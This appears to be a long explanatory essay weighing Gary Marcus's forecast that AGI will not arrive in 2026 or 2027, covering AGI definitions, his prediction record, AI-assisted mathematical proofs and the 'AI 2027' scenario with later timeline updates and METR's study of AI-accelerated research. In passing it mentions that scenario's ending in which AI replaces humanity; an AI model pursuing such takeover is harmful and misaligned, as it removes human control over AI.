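# Gary Marcus's prediction of no AGI in 2026 or 2027

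## What Marcus predicted and what he means by AGI

Gary Marcus is a cognitive scientist, a professor emeritus at New York University and a long-standing critic of the methods behind today's AI. He founded the machine-learning company Geometric Intelligence, which Uber later bought, and he writes a newsletter that had 50,000 subscribers at the start of 2025. In December 2025, he predicted in the newsletter that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not arrive in 2026 or 2027.

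AGI means roughly AI that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks. Definitions differ on how wide that range is, and on how well and how reliably the system has to perform. Much of the argument about Marcus concerns reliability.

He mainly criticises large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Developers train an LLM to predict text, then train it further to answer questions and carry out tasks. For years they improved LLMs mainly by scaling, which means adding computing power, data and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). In *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) argued that pure scaling had failed to produce AGI. He also repeatedly complains that LLMs hallucinate, which means they present false statements as fact.

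### The December 2025 post

Marcus published the forecast no later than 22 December 2025, the date of a blog entry about it, *6-7 AI Predictions from subject matter expert Gary Marcus* (2025). The full forecast, first in a list of "six or seven" predictions, is "We won't get to AGI in 2026 (or 7)." Marcus called it a holdover from the previous year and added, "At this point I doubt many people would publicly disagree". However, by the end of August 2026 Elon Musk was publicly predicting superhuman AI for everything digital by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) reported and rejected Musk's forecast in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage*.

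Marcus's other predictions were that humanoid robots for the home would remain demos, work on alternatives to LLMs would grow, people would look back on 2025 as the peak of an AI bubble, and a backlash would make AI an issue in the US midterm elections. He expected this list to prove less accurate than his last one because the field had become more open to new ideas, which made genuine progress more likely.

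Marcus named no architecture in the AGI sentence. He wrote that "we" would fall short by the end of 2027, which covers every approach, not only LLMs. This is a stronger claim than his theory needs. The theory, which the next section sets out, is that LLMs alone will not get there and that AGI will need other ingredients, probably including neurosymbolic AI (systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols, rules or programs). If a company unveiled a hybrid of that kind in mid-2027 and everyone agreed that it was AGI, the forecast would be wrong, but the theory would look better than it ever has. If funding dried up instead and 2027 ended without AGI, the forecast would be correct, but Marcus would not have learned much about the theory.

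Outsiders may not be able to tell whether a new system is a step toward AGI. In October 2026, OpenAI released a large batch of mathematical results from an unreleased model. Marcus (2026) objected in *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* that the company had disclosed nothing about the architecture. He wrote that the system could be "a legitimate step toward AGI" or a clever use of Lean, a program that checks proofs, in a field where computers can verify the answers.

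### Two definitions

Marcus's 2022 open letter, *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, defines AGI as a flexible and general intelligence whose "resourcefulness and reliability" match or exceed those of people. Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who helped coin the term, said he was happy with that definition.

The phrase is too vague to settle a bet, so Marcus attached five things that he expected AI to be unable to do in 2029:

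- watch a film and explain accurately what is going on
- read a novel and reliably answer questions about plot, character and motive
- work as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen
- reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain-language description
- turn arbitrary proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check

If AI managed three of the five, Marcus would lose. In June 2024 he clarified that a single system had to manage all three.

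The other definition is a joint one. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, define it as AI that at least equals a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the breadth and depth of its skills. Marcus is one of the paper's 33 authors. They start from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists derived from a century of test results, and they adapt the tests that psychologists give to people. Ten broad abilities carry 10% each, and only a score of 100% counts as AGI. These are the scores for the two models that they graded:

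| Ability (maximum 10%) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

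GPT-5 is a 2025 model, so its score is no guide to the systems of December 2026. There seem to be no official scores for newer models. The website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the paper gives totals only for GPT-4 and GPT-5, and *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on the original table. The paper specifies tasks, so anyone may grade a newer model, but it leaves the marking to human judgement, and two graders could therefore reach different totals.

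The total can also mislead. Hendrycks and colleagues give the example of a system that scores 90% overall but zero on long-term memory storage. Such a system couldn't retain what it learned yesterday, so they recommend publishing the whole profile of scores. They concede that equal weights are only one reasonable choice. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the deeper question of whether a test built for people measures the same property in a machine.

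In October 2025, Marcus and his 32 co-authors judged a score of 100% "unlikely in the next year". That is close to what he forecast for the first ten months of 2026, which supports his remark that few people would have disagreed at the time.

Whether a system counts as AGI can depend on which definition is used. The paper includes a trick question about the key strategy Napoleon used to win his South African campaign, which never happened. Imagine a system that outscores the typical adult on virtually every cognitive test but occasionally answers a question like this with a confident account of invented battles. It meets the looser definition of AGI that Legg offered in 2023, "better than typical human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks", because the typical adult knows less history and scores lower. It fails Marcus's 2022 definition, because a sensible adult who had never heard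 of the campaign would say so. It also fails the 2025 definition, but narrowly. Hallucination carries only 4 of the 100 points, so the system could reach 96%.

Marcus did not say which definition governs the December 2025 forecast, and a system could meet one without meeting the other. The 2025 paper leaves out physical skills, while one of the five tests from 2022 needs a robot in a kitchen. A system could also pass three of the five tests but fall short of the 2025 definition because it still has the amnesia that Hendrycks and colleagues describe.

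### His record

Marcus had made a similar forecast for 2025. In *25 AI Predictions for 2025*, he made seventeen predictions with high confidence, six with medium and two with low. "No AGI this year" was first in the high-confidence group. Twelve months later he reported that sixteen of the seventeen had proved correct, "by my count". He alone scored the predictions, and he did not publish a verdict for each one or say which had missed.

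The score of sixteen out of seventeen is less impressive than it sounds, because nine of the predictions are that something will "continue", such as hallucinations, reasoning errors, copyright lawsuits and thin US regulation. Forecasts like these are usually right, since most things don't change within a year. Other items depend on words such as "modest" or "far from reliable", which a less friendly marker could read differently. To his credit, Marcus acknowledges some errors. In the same post he reviewed his earlier predictions and admitted that he had been "flat out wrong about investors", having doubted that OpenAI would raise another big round.

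The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, also marks its own predictions, but it gives a verdict and a reason for each one. Of 69 forecasts made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses, a full-hit rate of 48%. Marcus's self-scored rate is about twice as high, but the two aren't directly comparable. The report aims to predict named events with thresholds and deadlines, and such predictions fail far more often than predictions that a known problem will persist.

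An outside writer who posts as davegoldblatt also had Claude and ChatGPT extract 2,218 testable claims from Marcus's newsletter and score them against the evidence as of March 2026. Marcus was right more often than wrong on the checkable claims, and did best on specific technical criticisms of AI systems. LLMs did the scoring, so the result is suggestive at most, but it fits the impression that he is better at describing what current systems get wrong than the sixteen-out-of-seventeen figure can show.

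The AGI item is the least informative of all. Someone who says "no AGI this year" every January will be right until the year AGI arrives, without needing any insight into AI. If a hypothetical sceptic puts the chance of AGI in a given year at 2% and an enthusiast puts it at 20%, both would answer no to a yes-or-no question. A year without AGI would favour the sceptic by a factor of only about 1.2 (98% against 80%), while a year in which AGI arrived would favour the enthusiast by a factor of ten. It would take twelve years without AGI to outweigh one arrival. Marcus attached no probability to the 2026–27 forecast, so nobody can score it this way. A year without AGI does count against people who predicted AGI for that year, as Musk did for 2025, but it barely separates Marcus from the many people who thought AGI possible but not yet likely.

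### The charge of moving goalposts

Critics also complain that Marcus could never lose, because he would always find a reason why the latest system did not count. In February 2025, the newsletter AGI Friday's *Bulls vs Bears* said he would keep moving the goalposts "until sentient robots carry him away". Its author wished that Marcus would commit to fixed criteria. By then he had done so twice, with the five tests of 2022 and the ten tasks in a bet he made with the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage at the end of 2024.

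In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) makes the charge against sceptics in general, without naming Marcus. Scott Aaronson is a computer scientist who wrote a paper with Marcus in 2022. He describes a "neverending shell game" in which sceptics say they will take notice when AI does some dramatic thing, then dismiss it when it happens and name another.

Marcus answered the charge in 2023, after Legg suggested that some people were setting the bar so high that most humans would not pass. "Whose goal post changed? Not mine," Marcus wrote. He pointed out that Legg had accepted the 2022 definition, and that two of the five tests had always been beyond ordinary untrained people. He argued that Legg had lowered the bar by switching to typical human performance, and added that nobody would buy a calculator that was merely better than the average person at arithmetic.

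Marcus is right about the wording of his definition. He has kept to flexibility, generality and reliability since 2022, and the one change to his tests, the single-system rule, only spells out what "general" already implied. He has been less consistent about the evidence he will accept. When four researchers argued in *Nature* that AI had already reached human-level intelligence, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus replied in a 2026 essay, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, that good performance does not settle the question, because different processes can produce the same behaviour. They also faulted LLMs for lacking persistent goals. But the five tests of 2022 and the ten abilities in the 2025 paper measure only behaviour, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* notes that the 2025 paper leaves out autonomous agency. A system could therefore pass both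 sets of tests and still fall short of the 2026 essay's standard.

His response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, has the same weakness. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it in November 2026 with Anthropic's Claude. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) called the result amazing but denied that it meant AGI had arrived, arguing that AGI would not have needed a human to guide the work. His conclusion may well be correct, because a proof in one field is little evidence of broad ability. But his reason is a poor one, because no well-educated adult could have proved the Riemann hypothesis without help either.

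## Marcus's case against AGI by the end of 2027

The December 2025 post gives only a few lines of reasons for the forecast. Marcus has made the fuller argument in pieces, in essays and interviews over many years. At its strongest, it runs like this:

1. LLMs generalise poorly. They do well on problems that resemble their training data and can fail on ones that don't, even when a person would find the new problem no harder.
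2. LLMs lack world models. A world model is an internal representation of things and how they change, which a system can consult and update. Without one, an LLM has nothing to check its sentences against, so it hallucinates and fails unpredictably.
3. Scaling brings diminishing returns on these faults. More data and computing power make the errors rarer but leave the cause in place.
4. AGI therefore needs new approaches, probably starting with neurosymbolic AI.
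5. The new approaches will not mature by the end of 2027.

In *How to Rethink A.I.*, a 2025 essay for The New York Times, Marcus wrote that more data helps LLMs "only to a degree" and that even very large models don't fully understand the concepts they encounter. He cited their botched answers and absurd drawings as signs of this. Hallucinations plausibly result from the lack of a world model, but they don't prove it. An LLM might also invent facts because its training rewarded confident guesses over admitting ignorance, in which case different training could fix the problem without a new architecture.

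Marcus has said least about timing, although his forecast depends on it. There is some historical support for expecting a new approach to take years, since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, about five years after the 2017 debut of the transformer, the network design behind today's LLMs. Marcus also had reason to expect slow progress on alternatives to LLMs. In a 2025 interview with Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, he complained that venture capitalists would fund only LLMs, which left "no oxygen" for anything else.

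### Sutskever and Sutton

In the December post, Marcus cited two prominent researchers as evidence that opinion was moving towards his view. One was Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and was its chief scientist until 2024. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2025 that the years from 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that an age of research would follow. He thought another hundredfold increase in scale would make a difference but would not transform what AI can do. He also said that models generalise far worse than people, and guessed that a system able to learn as people do was 5 to 20 years away.

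Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward), had spoken to Patel two months earlier. Sutton objected that LLMs learn to predict what a person would say rather than what will happen in the world, and that they don't keep learning from experience once they are in use.

Both men agreed with Marcus about the problem, but neither recommended his neurosymbolic solution. Sutton is famous for a 2019 essay arguing that general methods that exploit more computing power eventually beat methods that build in human knowledge, which is close to the opposite of the neurosymbolic programme. There seems to be no public record of either man changing his mind since. But both spoke before the results of 2026, so their remarks are evidence of the mood in late 2025, not of how they would judge the field today.

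### Claude Code and the neurosymbolic thesis

Marcus had fairly good evidence for his position at the start of 2026. OpenAI's leaders had promised that 2025 would bring useful agents, meaning AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own. In January, Newport's *Why Didn't AI "Join the Workforce" in 2025?* described OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent spending fourteen minutes failing to select a value from a drop-down menu. Marcus told Newport that companies were "building clumsy tools on top of clumsy tools" and that the underlying LLMs would never deliver what the companies had promised. Newport noted, however, that agents had become good at programming.

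By April, Marcus was calling one of those programming agents, Anthropic's Claude Code, the biggest advance in AI since the LLM. Claude Code consists of an LLM and a harness, the conventional software that supplies the model with files, runs its commands and controls what happens next. Its source code had leaked, and in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, Marcus pointed to a 3,167-line component of the harness with 486 branch points and IF-THEN rules nested twelve deep. He argued that this was classical symbolic AI, that Claude Code was therefore neurosymbolic, and that it owed its success to this design and not to scaling. He also counted Google DeepMind's protein-structure system AlphaFold and any chatbot that runs code as neurosymbolic.

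The harness clearly matters, but the leaked code can't show that it matters more than the model. *November Inflection* (2026), an essay on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, dates the big jump in AI programming to November 2025, when Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.5. Claude Code already existed by then, so a better model seems to have made much of the difference. The essay quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who describes models improving in small steps until they cross "an invisible capability line" and can solve many harder problems. This doesn't prove that scaling was responsible, since a model can improve without getting bigger. Marcus's confidence that it wasn't is no better supported, because the harness code doesn't show how Anthropic improved the model.

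His broad definition of "neurosymbolic" also creates a problem for the forecast. If running a program or calling a proof checker is enough, many of the leading systems of 2026 already qualify, and the absence of neurosymbolic AI is no longer a reason to expect AGI later. But Marcus describes neurosymbolic AI as only the "starting point" of a programme he set out in 2020, which also calls for better knowledge, reasoning and world models. He expects those to come "in time". The case against AGI by the end of 2027 then depends on how long they will take, which Marcus does not estimate.

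He has also softened his position on LLMs. In 2025 he wrote in *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* that "LLMs are not the way", and the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *Could an Alternative AI Save Us From a Bubble?* introduced him as someone who wanted to abandon them and start over. The claim that LLMs need other components around them has held up well in 2026, but the claim that the field should abandon LLMs has not, since Claude Code has one at its core.

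### Mathematics in autumn 2026

Mathematics is the hardest case for Marcus because an unsolved problem has no published solution for a model to imitate. However, some early AI results left doubt about whether the solutions were new. The mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by Paul Erdős, and 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, according to Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026). Finding a forgotten proof is useful, but it does not show that a system can go beyond its sources.

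The results of autumn 2026 are much harder to explain away. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical papers that an internal model had written. Marcus asked about the model's architecture, whether it produced each proof in one attempt or by iterating with Lean, and how often it failed. A model that solves 722 problems out of 1,000 is far more reliable than one that solves 722 out of a million, but the released papers would look the same in both cases.

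On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with Claude of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* that forecasters on Metaculus had expected a resolution in the 2040s as of July, and around 2035 as of a week before the release. Errors that large should lower confidence in any claim that some other advance can't happen within two years, including Marcus's claim about AGI.

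Alpöge released his proof as code in Lean, a proof checker, instead of as a conventional paper. Aaronson's *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) gives the code's length as 17.4 million lines. One day after the release, the organisations behind Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of formal mathematics, declared "full confidence" in the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Mathlib already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code without errors, and two independent tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement. Several separately written checkers then accepted the logic. Two of these checkers come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof.

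### How good is the proof?

Marcus replied on 22 November that the proof, at 250,000 pages, was "hardly elegant" and that, as far as he had heard, it introduced no new techniques or concepts.

The page count was wrong, though Marcus could not have known it. It came from Alpöge's announcement and referred to an unpublished prose version. The next day Alpöge admitted that the number was a "joke". *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000 pages. That is still very long, but most of the formal proof was also unnecessary. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a Lean version of about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original. The number theorist Michael Rubinstein ran a full set of checks on this version, and it passed them all (Rubinstein,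 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*).

Marcus's remark about new techniques also looks mistaken. According to Alpöge's announcement, the central idea adapts a method that Sergei Stepanov found in the 1960s for proving an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis in a simpler setting, that of curves over finite number systems. Stepanov built a polynomial that vanishes many times over at each of the points he wanted to count. A polynomial can have only so many zeros, counting repeats, so this caps the number of points. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of vanishing many times over, so Alpöge and Claude imitated it with a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one kind of highly symmetric function into another. For a sum over primes of length X, Claude proposed a chain of length √X, a suggestion Alpöge singled out as astonishing.

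No one can yet follow the whole argument. Maier (2026) wrote in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that even Alpöge could not explain it from end to end. Rubinstein's guide for human readers runs to 265 pages and still depends on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright. This is a loss for mathematicians, who want proofs to teach them something. But poor exposition does little to reduce the capability that finding the proof required.

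### Marcus's replies

Alpöge's account partly supports Marcus's objection that the work needed a human guide. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas from a toy problem and found the right setting to try them in. Then, he wrote, Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". An earlier attempt also supports Marcus. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that it had asked Claude to resolve the Riemann hypothesis and that Claude had failed, but had unintentionally produced a new partial result.

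The point about human guidance was already weaker by December. On 2 December, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. A linear operator is a rule that transforms the points of a space while respecting addition and scaling. The problem asks whether every bounded operator on a certain infinite-dimensional space (a separable complex Hilbert space) must map some smaller closed subspace, other than zero, into itself. An internal Claude model constructed an operator that doesn't, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found that three independent checkers accepted the Lean proof and that its formal statement matches the original question. Anthropic credited the model with the work and said the researchers read and confirmed the argument and improved the presentation.

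Within two weeks of the Riemann proof, a model had settled another famous problem, and no one was credited with steering it as Alpöge had been. People presumably still chose the problem and set the model running, and one success doesn't mean that a model could have proved the Riemann hypothesis unaided. But anyone who argues against AGI on the grounds that models need an expert guide now has to explain why they will still need one through 2027. The paper is only five pages long, as Antipov (2026) reported in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* ("Five pages against a century of research"), so AI proofs aren't always long.

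Marcus also compared the Riemann proof to Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. He wrote that Deep Blue was an amazing use of brute force but "didn't generalize to all that much else". The comparison has some merit, since chess and formal mathematics both have exact rules and a clear test of success. But Deep Blue could only play chess, while Claude models also write software, work that Marcus had praised in April. "Brute force" also doesn't describe a five-page construction very well. The comparison would be stronger if Anthropic turned out to have trained its internal model almost entirely for mathematics.

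Marcus's best reply is that Alpöge and Claude could use Lean, a program that catches every invalid step, and a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds of people or more had built over years. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus pointed out that he had predicted in 2024 that verifiable methods would help mathematics more than other fields, and so far he has been right.

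### Beyond the proof checker

Formal mathematics is a verifiable domain, meaning a program can check whether an answer is right. A model can make many mistakes there and still succeed, because the checker rejects them. Aaronson observed in November that nobody had needed to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate, while several results without one had failed. OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 October papers within a day because of a sign error. That low rate includes only errors that people found quickly in papers OpenAI chose to release.

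Another figure from the October release supports Marcus's case more strongly. Novaknown reports that about 38 of OpenAI's 290 machine-checked files, or 13%, did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper. Lean can confirm that a proof is valid, but it can't check whether the theorem is the one its author meant to prove. People had to find those mismatches by comparing the formal statements with the papers. The Riemann proof avoided this problem because experts had already agreed on the formal statement. Doctors and contract lawyers have no formal statement to work from, so Lean can't check most of their work.

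Physics shows the same gap. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), a survey of ten days of AI results in November, lists a "machine-verified" proof of the Riemann hypothesis next to a "candidate" framework for quantum gravity and a "proposed" definition of the Standard Model, the main theory of particle physics. The physics may be just as good as the proof, but no program can certify it, and experiments could take years.

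Evidence on everyday reliability is thinner. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), Marcus wrote in November that AI systems "remain poor at following instructions", but he gave no error rates. He cited studies that found little return on investment, but a company can lose money on a tool that works. Mowshowitz (2026), who is far more impressed by AI, made a related complaint in *AI #197*. He judged that OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but had taken "steps back on many forms of usefulness". This is one user's opinion of one model, but it fits Marcus's view that AI can be brilliant on hard problems and still unreliable on ordinary ones.

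The opposing view is that verifiable domains cover far more than mathematics. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could cause human extinction, argued after the Riemann proof that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Programming is partly testable, since a computer can run the code and check whether it works. Habits a model learns from checkable problems, such as testing its own steps and abandoning a bad approach, may also carry over to problems that nobody can check. The mathematics results alone can't settle whether this happens, because they all come from the domain where answers can be checked most reliably.

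Yudkowsky's most important example was AI research. Part of that work is testable, because a developer can measure whether a new training method improves a model's scores, but choosing which methods to try still takes judgement. If AI can take over enough of both, it could help build the missing ingredients on Marcus's list, which would cast doubt on his assumption that they will take longer than two years.

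## The case for AGI by the end of 2027

The most detailed case that AI will soon take over AI research is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) published in April 2025. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that uses each of its models to help build the next. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland ranked first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Their group, the AI Futures Project, has revised its dates several times since, most recently in November 2026.

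### From coding to superhuman AI

The scenario depends on a feedback loop in which better AI speeds up AI research, which produces better AI. Kokotajlo and colleagues measure the effect with a multiplier. At a multiplier of 1.5, OpenBrain makes as much progress on algorithms in one week as it would in a week and a half without AI. The multiplier excludes growth in computing power, which they credit with about half of all AI progress.

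In early 2026 the multiplier is 1.5, and by January 2027 a model called Agent-2 has raised it to 3. In March 2027, Agent-3 automates coding. OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders working at 30 times normal speed. Yet the multiplier rises only to 4, because other parts of research become bottlenecks.

The missing skill is research taste, the ability to choose which questions and experiments are worth pursuing. OpenBrain uses its new coding workforce to build training environments that teach it. By September 2027, Agent-4 is better at AI research than any person, and AI then overtakes people at everything else. The authors thought the events of 2027 could plausibly unfold about five times faster or slower. At the slow end, those events would take until the end of 2031.

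The AI Futures Project now tracks three milestones along this path:

- **Automated Coder (AC):** an AI company would sooner lay off its software engineers than stop using AI for coding.
- **Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR):** a company would sooner rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.
- **Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI):** AI is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

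Of the three milestones, TED-AI is the closest to AGI, and AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) treats the two as the same thing. Reaching only AC or SAR would not refute Marcus's prediction. A company could reach AC while its engineers still did useful work, because AC only requires that losing the AI would hurt the company more than losing the engineers. An SAR might be very bad at law or medicine.

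TED-AI is a higher standard than the well-educated adult in the 2025 definition Marcus co-signed, so AGI by that definition could arrive before TED-AI. But the "virtually all" in TED-AI's definition allows exceptions, so a TED-AI that sometimes hallucinated could fall short of a perfect score under the 2025 definition.

### Marcus's critique

In *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Marcus called the story "a work of fiction, not a work of science". He argued that it depends on a series of longshots that all have to happen on time. To illustrate, he supposed eight independent steps with a 5% chance each. The chance of all eight happening is 0.05⁸, or about 4 in 100 billion.

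That calculation is very weak evidence about whether AGI will arrive by the end of 2027. Marcus was estimating the chance of the whole story, including an ending in which AI replaces humanity, and AGI could arrive without most of it. The steps also aren't independent, because if AI becomes excellent at AI research, every later advance becomes more likely. Marcus picked the 5% for the sake of argument, and at 50% per step the same calculation gives 1 in 256.

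His objection about the mechanism is much better. He complained that "AI 2027" never explains how OpenBrain builds each new agent, beyond saying that it trains on huge amounts of synthetic (AI-generated) data. Marcus accepted that this works for mathematics and coding, where a program can check the answers. But nobody knows how to generate reliable training data on what would happen if India and Pakistan fought a war with drones, or how a 30% tariff would affect the world economy.

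*AI 2027* offers a thin answer. In its story, models are good enough at judging subjective work by spring 2027 that OpenBrain can train on their judgments. If that happens, the methods that worked for mathematics could work almost anywhere. *AI 2027* assumes this step, which is the one Marcus has most reason to doubt.

Marcus also predicted that agents like Agent-1 would probably remain in a "just a demo, still being debugged" phase for years. He was wrong, as Claude Code was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by February 2026, two months before Marcus praised it. He was more careful about coding in general, conceding that an appendix to the scenario made "a decent argument" that superhuman coding might arrive by 2027.

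Kokotajlo and colleagues do not seem to have answered Marcus directly, but they did respond to a related objection from the software entrepreneur Steve Newman. Newman argued that research can speed up only as much as its slowest part allows, so a single task that resists automation would spoil the forecast. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027: Media, Reactions, Criticism* endorsed a reply by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who wrote that no such task remains once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything they do. Greenblatt accepted that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still slow progress, but thought that better research taste would get far more out of each experiment. This reply addresses Newman's objection only for the period after SAR and doesn't show that AI can reach SAR by 2027.

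### How the forecasts moved

As a group, the authors never thought AGI by the end of 2027 more likely than not. In a note they added in November 2025, they explained that 2027 had been their most likely year, but their medians (the dates by which they thought AGI was as likely to have arrived as not) were later. Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing.

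By December 2025 their dates had moved further out. Marcus, in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, announced that AGI "ain't actually coming in 2027" and that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that it probably wouldn't come this decade. Then the dates started moving back. These are the medians for Automated Coder:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | late 2029 | early 2032 |
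| April 2026 | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 |

The April change came mostly from measurements by METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models. METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled person. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered the time horizon he requires for an Automated Coder from three years to one year, at 80% reliability. The second revision is a judgement about what the milestone requires, so it is weaker evidence than the measured trend.

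In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) had also checked the scenario against events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had reached 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%, but OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of the prediction. With more data, Lifland and Kokotajlo raised the overall figure to about 75% in July, and by August they put it at 70 to 90%. They were grading their own predictions, but unlike Marcus they published every prediction with its result.

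In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) described their August forecasts as only slightly shorter. They also introduced a simple model of coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The model assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. That gives May 2028. His overall median was earlier because he also weighed other evidence.

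The date depends heavily on the starting value for uplift. Anthropic's staff estimated their own uplift at 4, which would bring the date forward to about September 2027. A METR experiment found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought that was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Starting from 1.2 would push the date back to about May 2029.

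### METR's study of Anthropic

The forecasts jumped on 10 November 2026, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that SAR would probably arrive in 2027 and gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. The biggest reason for the jump was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published five days earlier.

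METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and held about fifteen interviews with employees. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use its models for free. The main measurement was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the period from March 2024, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based on this and on evidence it could not publish, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times.

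METR also guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program, but now try far more ideas with AI.

Lifland and colleagues turned these two numbers, the measured speed-up of 1.9 and AI's 80% share of it, into a speed-up of about 1.7 from AI alone. Because speed-ups multiply, AI's factor is 1.9 to the power of 0.8, or about 1.67, and the factor for all other causes is 1.9 to the power of 0.2, or about 1.14. Simple addition gives a similar answer. The pace rose by 90% of the old rate, and AI accounts for 80% of that increase, or 72 percentage points, which gives a speed-up of 1.72.

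The authors estimate that a speed-up of 1.7 means real progress is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Under their August model, the chance of reaching that speed-up by November was less than 4%, even with Kokotajlo's aggressive settings.

The speed-up of the researchers themselves must be much larger than 1.7. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Suppose that better algorithms and more computing power each supply half of AI progress. To double the total while computing power grows at its old rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast. But researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace with the same experimental resources takes nine times the labour (3²). Allowing for uncertainty, Cotra gets a range of about four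 to nine. She then raises her estimate to about ten because each new improvement is harder to find than the last.

Anthropic's staff reported a roughly twelvefold speed-up in informal Slack polls, which seems to support Cotra. But *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR treated the polls as very loose evidence. Her result also depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally, which nobody has established.

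### How far to trust the doubling

METR's central estimate may be right, but readers have to take it largely on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and METR wrote that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". The redactions cover most of the grounds for the 80% figure. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help its competitors go faster. Members of METR's team also disagreed about the doubling.

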